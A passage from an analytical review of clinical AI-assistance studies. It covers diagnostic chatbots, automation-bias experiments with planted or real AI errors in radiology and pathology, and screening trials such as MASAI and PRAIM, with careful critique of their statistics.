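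The groups were small and made up of different people, so the contrast may reflect the individuals rather than the order. Still, it shows that answering first does not guarantee an independent final answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, physicians also committed to an assessment before they saw RareLens's output. The researchers suggest that this made the physicians slow to change their minds, but they did not compare this order with another.

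In Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, simultaneous review did better than a hand-off. That result does not settle whether the doctor should answer first, because a doctor who answers and then revises still weighs both opinions.

### Asking, adopting and rejecting

In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, physicians didn't have to write prompts. Those in the AI group gave an answer, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. In 178 answers, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis. After seeing the suggestion, the physicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong.

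They seldom made the opposite mistake of abandoning a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues report that this happened to only 1 of 69 correct answers. But the 69 appear to include all the answers that were correct at first, and GPT-5 was presumably right on some of those cases. Fewer than 69 correct answers were therefore exposed to wrong advice, so the rate of harm among those exposed is higher than 1 in 69.

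Huang and colleagues found a similar reluctance among specialists to change their answers. The five who gave their own opinion before reading PULSE's output corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after reading it.

Percentages can make the harm from bad advice look smaller than it is. In the first stage of Chen and colleagues' study, physicians decided whether a disease might be rare. With RareLens, they corrected 49.8% of their errors and changed 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but they had started with many more correct answers than errors. If unaided accuracy was 76.4%, the lowest figure among the three groups, the 1,287 cases would give about 150 corrections and 70 new errors, or nearly one new error for every two corrections. In Everett and colleagues' trial, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the AI's second opinion and fell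 in 8%.

Each of the three failures needs a different remedy. Pasting in the whole record or running the AI automatically helps when a doctor asks too little, but not when a doctor reads the right diagnosis and dismisses it. Encouraging doctors to accept more advice would help with that, but it would also lead them to accept more errors. If the kidney physicians had accepted every suggestion, they would have scored about 77%, like GPT-5, and made all its mistakes. They needed a way to tell which suggestions were right, which overall accuracy figures do not provide. These trials also offer little evidence about how doctors respond when the AI is often wrong, which researchers can study by planting errors in its advice.

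### Members of the public

Patients know less than doctors about how to question a chatbot or judge its reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally use.

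When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people who used other sources.

In the conversations, participants often left out details that the model needed, and the model did not always ask for them. When a model did name a relevant condition, participants did not always include it in their answer. The participants were not ill themselves, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or might be too frightened to do so. The models are also old now. A newer one might ask better follow-up questions, but a high score on complete written cases would not show whether it does.

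### From written cases to clinics

A prepared case gives the doctor the facts that they would have to uncover in a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is closer to practice because it tests an AI that assists during a simulated consultation. Physicians included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without the AI (65%) and 105 of 140 with it (75%). The adjusted difference was 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6).

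Li and colleagues then tested OrthoPilot in a working hospital. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients to standard care or to care in which physicians received OrthoPilot's advice before making the final decision. With OrthoPilot, patients had shorter stays, and the number treated per bed over the eight months rose from 11.90 to 13.06. Physicians' ratings of the mental demands of their work fell from 65 to 49, and patients were more satisfied with the information they received.

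These results come from real care, but they concern efficiency, workload and patients' experience. The trial's main outcomes did not include diagnostic accuracy, complications or readmissions. Patients may have gone home sooner because their care was better organised, or because staff discharged some of them too early.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and raises an alert when it detects a possible mistake, so the clinician does not have to think of a question. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found relative reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues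 attribute these reductions partly to an active effort to get clinicians to use it. The tool also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, and the reviewers judged care from those notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be in the record-keeping.

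## Experiments with wrong AI advice

To see how people respond when an AI is wrong, some researchers plant errors in its advice, and others select cases that a real system got wrong. Both methods test for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence. This bias can lead people to adopt a wrong suggestion (a commission error) or overlook something the AI did not flag (an omission error).

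### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

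| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

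The gap between the last two columns is larger than the harm done by wrong advice, because the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have chosen the correct category in 70% of cases on their own. Right advice would then have raised their accuracy by about 12 points, and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 25. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

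In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Each group apparently had only three people, so the differences between groups are uncertain, but the false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers.

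Training in the specialty also seemed to protect senior residents from wrong AI advice in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates agreed with expert opinion, and the others were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Among early-stage residents, the drop was larger when the patient had cancer, from 92% to 48%.

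The senior residents evidently noticed the errors, because they gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5. They may have resisted bad advice better than the veterans in the mammography experiment because they could check it more easily, though neither experiment tested this explanation. A written case states the findings, and an estimate of 10% looks absurd beside a description of an obvious cancer. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to interpret the image first, and the suggestion can influence that interpretation.

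People may respond to a colleague's mistakes in much the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general readiness to accept advice, which replacing the software with a second doctor would not remove. However, the software can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

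### Missing what the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They had a median of 14 years' experience. They read every case without AI and then again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software, which marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm.

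On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. The software was a real product that actually made these errors, and the unaided readings show that the readers could see most of the cancers they later overlooked.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%, so readers wrongly recalled fewer of them when they saw the AI's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the software showed two marks with scores of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

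Readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session could also explain both results, because they would then find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found this combination in another set rich in cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. The NHS readers always worked unaided first, so the effect of the software is also hard to separate from the effect of seeing the cases a second time.

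The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers searched less thoroughly. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, a small but statistically significant difference. Their gaze did not change when the AI was right. But readers cannot tell whether an unmarked mammogram is healthy or contains a missed cancer, so if they relax whenever the AI marks nothing, they should do so in both cases. Only six of the 60 mammograms were healthy ones that the AI had correctly left unmarked, which is too few to detect such an effect.

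Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding more marks, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict for any given model, because lowering the threshold produces more marks. The aneurysm experiment also suggests that less experienced readers may not dismiss the extra false marks.

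### When errors are rare

Dratsch and colleagues made the AI wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a clinic would accept. By the same identity that gives team accuracy from an AI's hits and misses, the very experienced radiologists' average was

0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5% = 71.3%.

If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases and the radiologists behaved as before, the average would be

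0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% = 80.5%.

| Experience | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The second column is based on the assumption that vigilance does not change as errors become rarer, so that the very experienced radiologists would still catch 45.5% of them. This may not hold, because AI errors would become rare targets, which people tend to overlook, as the experiment by Evans and colleagues showed for cancers. Someone who has just seen the software be right 50 times in a row also has less reason to check the next answer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser similarly argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well may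 overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could see an improvement even as its radiologists became less vigilant. Suppose that an AI errs in 5% of cases, and the very experienced radiologists come to trust it so much that they keep 95% of its correct answers but catch only 10% of its errors. Their accuracy would be about 91%, ten points higher than in the table, but the number of AI errors they miss would rise from 27 to 45 per 1,000 cases.

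The experiment may also have understated or overstated vigilance from the start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that some studies have found people rely on an AI less after seeing it fail early. Twelve errors in 40 cases may have made some radiologists more cautious, while the ten correct practice cases would have had the opposite effect. To settle this, researchers would need to give similar readers the same wrong suggestions among either many or few correct ones, which none of the experiments described here did.

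Real screening software also makes a different mix of errors from the one Taib and colleagues used, which had equal numbers of false alarms and missed cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening mammograms. At the strictest threshold for which it gives pooled figures, the software raised a false alarm in about 10.8% of examinations and missed a cancer in about 0.12%, or about 90 false alarms for every missed cancer.

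If the fall from 71% to 39% applied to those 12 cancers, radiologists would find about four fewer of them per 10,000 examinations. That is a serious loss in a programme that finds around 50 cancers in the same number of women. The software may also help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed, but an experiment with selected errors cannot show whether those extra cancers would outnumber the ones lost.

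### Fewer mistakes overall, and some new ones

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) measured both the benefits and the harms of AI advice. Eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 slides of laryngeal (voice-box) biopsies with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI classed each slide as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer), or invasive carcinoma, and gave a confidence score.

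Help from the AI raised the pathologists' accuracy on carcinoma from 90.2% to 92.7% and their sensitivity from 82.7% to 88.8%. Each of the eight pathologists read 39 carcinoma slides both with and without AI. Out of 312 readings in each condition, they missed the cancer in about 54 without AI and in 35 with it.

The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas. In the 48 assisted readings of those six slides, the pathologists also missed the carcinoma 19 times, a catch rate of about 60%. In five of those 19 readings, spread over four slides, the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma when working without AI. Although these five readings are few compared with the overall reduction in missed cancers, they are the clearest cases of harm.

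The other 14 shared misses are weaker evidence of automation bias, because the pathologists apparently missed those carcinomas without AI as well. The slides were difficult, with crushed tissue, cuts at an awkward angle or cancer growing beneath a normal surface. Researchers can plant errors in any case, but a real AI tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people. In most of the remaining missed carcinomas, the pathologist made the opposite mistake, choosing high-grade dysplasia when the AI had correctly identified the cancer, usually with high confidence.

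Experiments can measure how often people would have made the AI's mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that produced suggestions during every consultation but showed them to the physician in only some. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% where it was hidden. Counting every match with a visible suggestion as automation bias would therefore overstate the effect about threefold. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and the research team had ties to the software's maker.

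### Pathologists under time pressure

Experiments without a time limit may understate how much busy clinicians rely on AI. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with predictions from a real AI that was accurate on about half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

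The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the genetic test depends on whether the figure is above or below a threshold, which was 25% in this study, and the AI changed slightly more of these decisions for the worse than for the better. Among the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to its correct one 29 times.

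Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies in other specialties. That is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher among estimates where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. But nobody gave a second estimate without AI, and some people close to the 25% line might have crossed it anyway.

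There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without, but time pressure may have made them worse. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, though the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases. There is firmer evidence that people relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, the average over all images rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant difference.

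Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that participants relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A clinician's confidence in an assisted answer may therefore come partly from the AI, so a supervisor should not take that confidence as a sign that the clinician has checked the advice.

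The countdown also imitated the time pressure of a busy laboratory imperfectly. In a laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and a pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult one.

### Training and warnings

In RSNA's press release about the mammography experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have since tried several such remedies, with mixed results.

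*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

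The score covers all six cases, although the AI advice was wrong in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model, so the average loss may also understate the effect on those who did.

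The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from wrong AI advice. Whether it helped at all is unknown because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. Physicians without the course might also have lost 14 points, or more.

Vicente and Matute compared people who received a warning with people who did not. Their participants, who were not clinicians, classified tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, based on which of two cell colours was more common. An AI that made systematic errors helped them. In the first experiment, some participants were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped.

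The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. Participants who used the AI after receiving the warning still made more errors than this group. People could do the task well alone, so the AI's correct advice could do little to offset its mistakes. In a clinic where the AI is better than the clinicians, using it could reduce errors overall, but a warning could then cause errors by making people reject good advice.

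### Confidence scores and explanations

Confidence scores can warn users of AI errors, but their main weakness is that users may accept the wrong answer anyway. In the laryngeal biopsy study, the AI missed six carcinomas and displayed a low confidence score each time. Two of the less experienced pathologists still accepted its diagnoses of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia on such slides, despite having received a written guide and a video tutorial.

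The scores did indicate when the advice was useful. On slides with high scores, the pathologists' agreement with the reference standard rose from 0.73 without AI to 0.81 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On slides with low scores, it hardly changed (0.52 without AI and 0.53 with it). Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert to make a low score harder to ignore, but they did not test one.

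Explanations are supposed to help clinicians judge the advice itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane, of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues. In sessions at least a month apart, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps of the areas the AI responded to most strongly. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category, which made them wrong but plausible.

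| | Followed wrong advice, AI only | Followed wrong advice, AI with heatmaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's answer shown before the radiologist's first reading | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI's answer shown after the radiologist's first reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Each percentage is based on 180 readings. Forming an opinion first barely protected the radiologists, which fits the results of the language-model trials. The heatmaps appear to have helped much more, especially for the least experienced radiologists. When they saw the AI's answer first, their rate was 41.7% without heatmaps and 20% with them.

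The order of the sessions weakens this conclusion. The heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every case twice and had perhaps learned to distrust the AI. The heatmaps may also have revealed the planted errors, because if they still reflected the AI's original output, they would sometimes have contradicted the altered recommendation. When a real AI mistakes a harmless spot for a cancer, the heatmap highlights that spot and may make the mistake more convincing. According to Vicente and Matute, studies of explanations in general have had mixed results, and some have found that explanations increase over-reliance.

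### Telling readers when to ignore the AI

A simpler approach is to tell radiologists when the AI is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented at a radiology conference. The system sorts mammograms into three zones: one where a positive prediction is reliable, one where a negative prediction is reliable, and an uncertain zone where it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with a standard AI and about 95% with the three zones. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

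This is the largest improvement in any of these tests of remedies, but the test set must have contained a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women the radiologists cleared were free of cancer. In ordinary screening, that figure would be above 99% even if the radiologists missed every cancer. Bahl says that larger studies and more varied screening populations are needed.

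Higher sensitivity also does not show that the radiologists caught more of the AI's errors. They may have gained some of it by following correct predictions more readily, which the system encourages in two of its three zones. If the AI wrongly placed a cancer in the reliably negative zone, the radiologist would have added reason to believe that nothing was there. The AI in the laryngeal study did make errors with high confidence, wrongly labelling two slides as carcinoma. The pathologists corrected both false alarms, but the NHS readers had far more trouble with cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

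## Prospective trials in radiology

The experiments with wrong advice did not show whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) comes much closer to answering this question, because its researchers counted both the cancers found at screening and those diagnosed later among more than 100,000 women.

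### How MASAI divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happened next:

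| Risk score | Radiologists who read it | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | One | No |
| 8 or 9 (intermediate) | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes |

About 7% of examinations scored 10. The system also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women with these examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

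Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were supposed to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. Evans and colleagues had found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and Hernström and colleagues chose to show the score early because they hoped this kind of bias could be useful. A radiologist who knows that an examination is high-risk may search it harder, and one who knows that it is low-risk may recall fewer healthy women.

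A computer assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the group, but the radiologists did. Only 172 women opted out, so the results describe nearly everyone who came for screening.

### More cancers from fewer readings

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
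| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The saving in hours may differ from 44%, since nobody timed the readings and a high-risk examination probably takes longer than a low-risk one.

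The extra detections in MASAI amount to about 14 per 10,000 women. The experiment by Taib and colleagues implied that radiologists might miss about four more cancers per 10,000 because they are less careful when the AI marks nothing. If that happened in MASAI, the extra detections outweighed the missed cancers. The radiologists also didn't always follow the software's flags, recalling only 38.9% of the women flagged as extra-high risk, despite their instructions.

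The advantage seems to have grown during the trial. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For the remaining women, about 13,000 in each group, subtraction gives 94 cancers with AI and 59 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and came to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls. The numbers are small, so the increase could also be due to chance.

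### Non-inferiority and the 12% reduction

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that screening has improved when some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this rate after two years of follow-up. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, which is the source of the widely reported "12% reduction".

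The researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, not improvement. This makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, in this case far less work for radiologists. They set the margin, the largest increase in interval cancers they would accept, at 20%, so the AI would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio lay below 1.20. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

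The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. An interval of 0.65 to 0.95 would have established a reduction, whereas one of 0.80 to 1.30 would not have established even non-inferiority.

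The estimated absolute difference is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

The Lancet's press text, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as a finding. So does a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). An expert panel more cautiously calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these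 counts only descriptively, and even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, could be due to chance.

The difference in sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which in the AI group is 338 out of 420. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 out of 431). Finding a harmless tumour raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one, so the higher sensitivity does not prove the benefit that the interval cancers could not.

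### Early detection or overdiagnosis

Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these must be tumours that doctors would have found at a later screening without AI. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms, and the women would have had unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

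When the interim results came out, the Italian researchers Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti asked whether the additional in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, were harmless, Springer Medicine reports. In the full trial, AI-supported reading found 23 more in situ cancers and 53 more invasive ones. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three cases in each group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

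MASAI covered only one screening round, and later rounds could help to explain the extra cancers found with AI. If the number of cancers detected in the control group catches up, the AI mostly found cancers earlier, but if the gap remains, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its senior researcher, Kristina Lång, says in Live Science's *A second set of eyes* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for mortality. Even if she is right, the rate did not clearly fall in the trial, so it cannot show that deaths will fall.

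### Which part of the package worked

MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the marks, the risk scores or the instruction to recall extra-high-risk women. Triage may have caused some cancers to be missed, since most examinations lost their second reader, and the marks and scores may have more than made up for that loss. Separating these effects would require a trial with more groups, for example one group with triage but no marks and another with marks and two readers for every examination.

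The trial also did not test the AI alone. The software never analysed the control group's mammograms, and a radiologist read every examination in the other group. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls, more than three times the actual number, but the manufacturer did not design that threshold for diagnosis. A fair test of the AI alone would need a threshold chosen for recall.

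Other programmes may get different results. All the sites used the same AI system and mammography machines from the same manufacturer, and Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced radiologists were much more likely to follow wrong advice, so a clinic with junior readers might see a smaller benefit.

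### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German study PRAIM was larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use AI software from Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it. Some members of the research team worked for Vara.

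The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5% or so, it showed a "safety net" alert, but only if the radiologist had already judged the images clear. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 cases and changed their minds in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

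Because radiologists could choose which software to use, the AI group ended up with more of the healthy women, which the researchers had not expected. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

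Eisemann and colleagues abandoned their original analysis and reweighted the data to compare examinations with similar AI tags and the same radiologists. This gave rates of 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Several checks supported the adjustment, including a placebo comparison that should have shown no effect and showed almost none. However, more than half of the adjusted difference comes from this correction, which MASAI did not need.

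In PRAIM, detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, but detection of invasive cancers rose by only 7.8%, with an interval from a 4.3% decrease to a 21.3% increase. The study therefore does not establish that the AI helped radiologists find more invasive cancers, and its results are more consistent with overdiagnosis than MASAI's are.

### ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM: the same women read both ways

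In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI independently examined the mammograms of about 55,000 women. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could calculate what each combination would have found. One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. This satisfied the study's test for non-inferiority.

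The AI and one radiologist together flagged more women than two radiologists did, yet recalls fell by 4%. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), the researchers credited the consensus discussion for the drop. They calculated that in a population of 100,000 women, the AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the net saving would be about 92,000 readings.

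The panel's discussion may also have limited the AI's contribution. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This would be expected if the panel demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI's flag than on a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as saying that this behaviour could cause studies to underestimate the AI's benefit.

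The South Korean study AI-STREAM tested AI in a setting where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. *The AI-STREAM Study* explains that radiologists read the images of 24,543 women first without AI and then with it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), reports detection rates of 5.01 per 1,000 without AI and 5.70 with it, or about 17 more cancers. Recall rates did not differ significantly. Because the design was sequential, some of the gain may come from looking at the images twice. The baseline was also easier to improve on than in the European studies, which compared AI with two radiologists.

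| Study | What the AI did | Comparison | How groups were formed | Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| MASAI | Chose one or two readers, marked images | Two radiologists | At random | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| PRAIM | Tagged normal cases, questioned some clearances | Two radiologists | By radiologists' choice | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two readers | Two radiologists | Same women | 4.7 and 4.5 |
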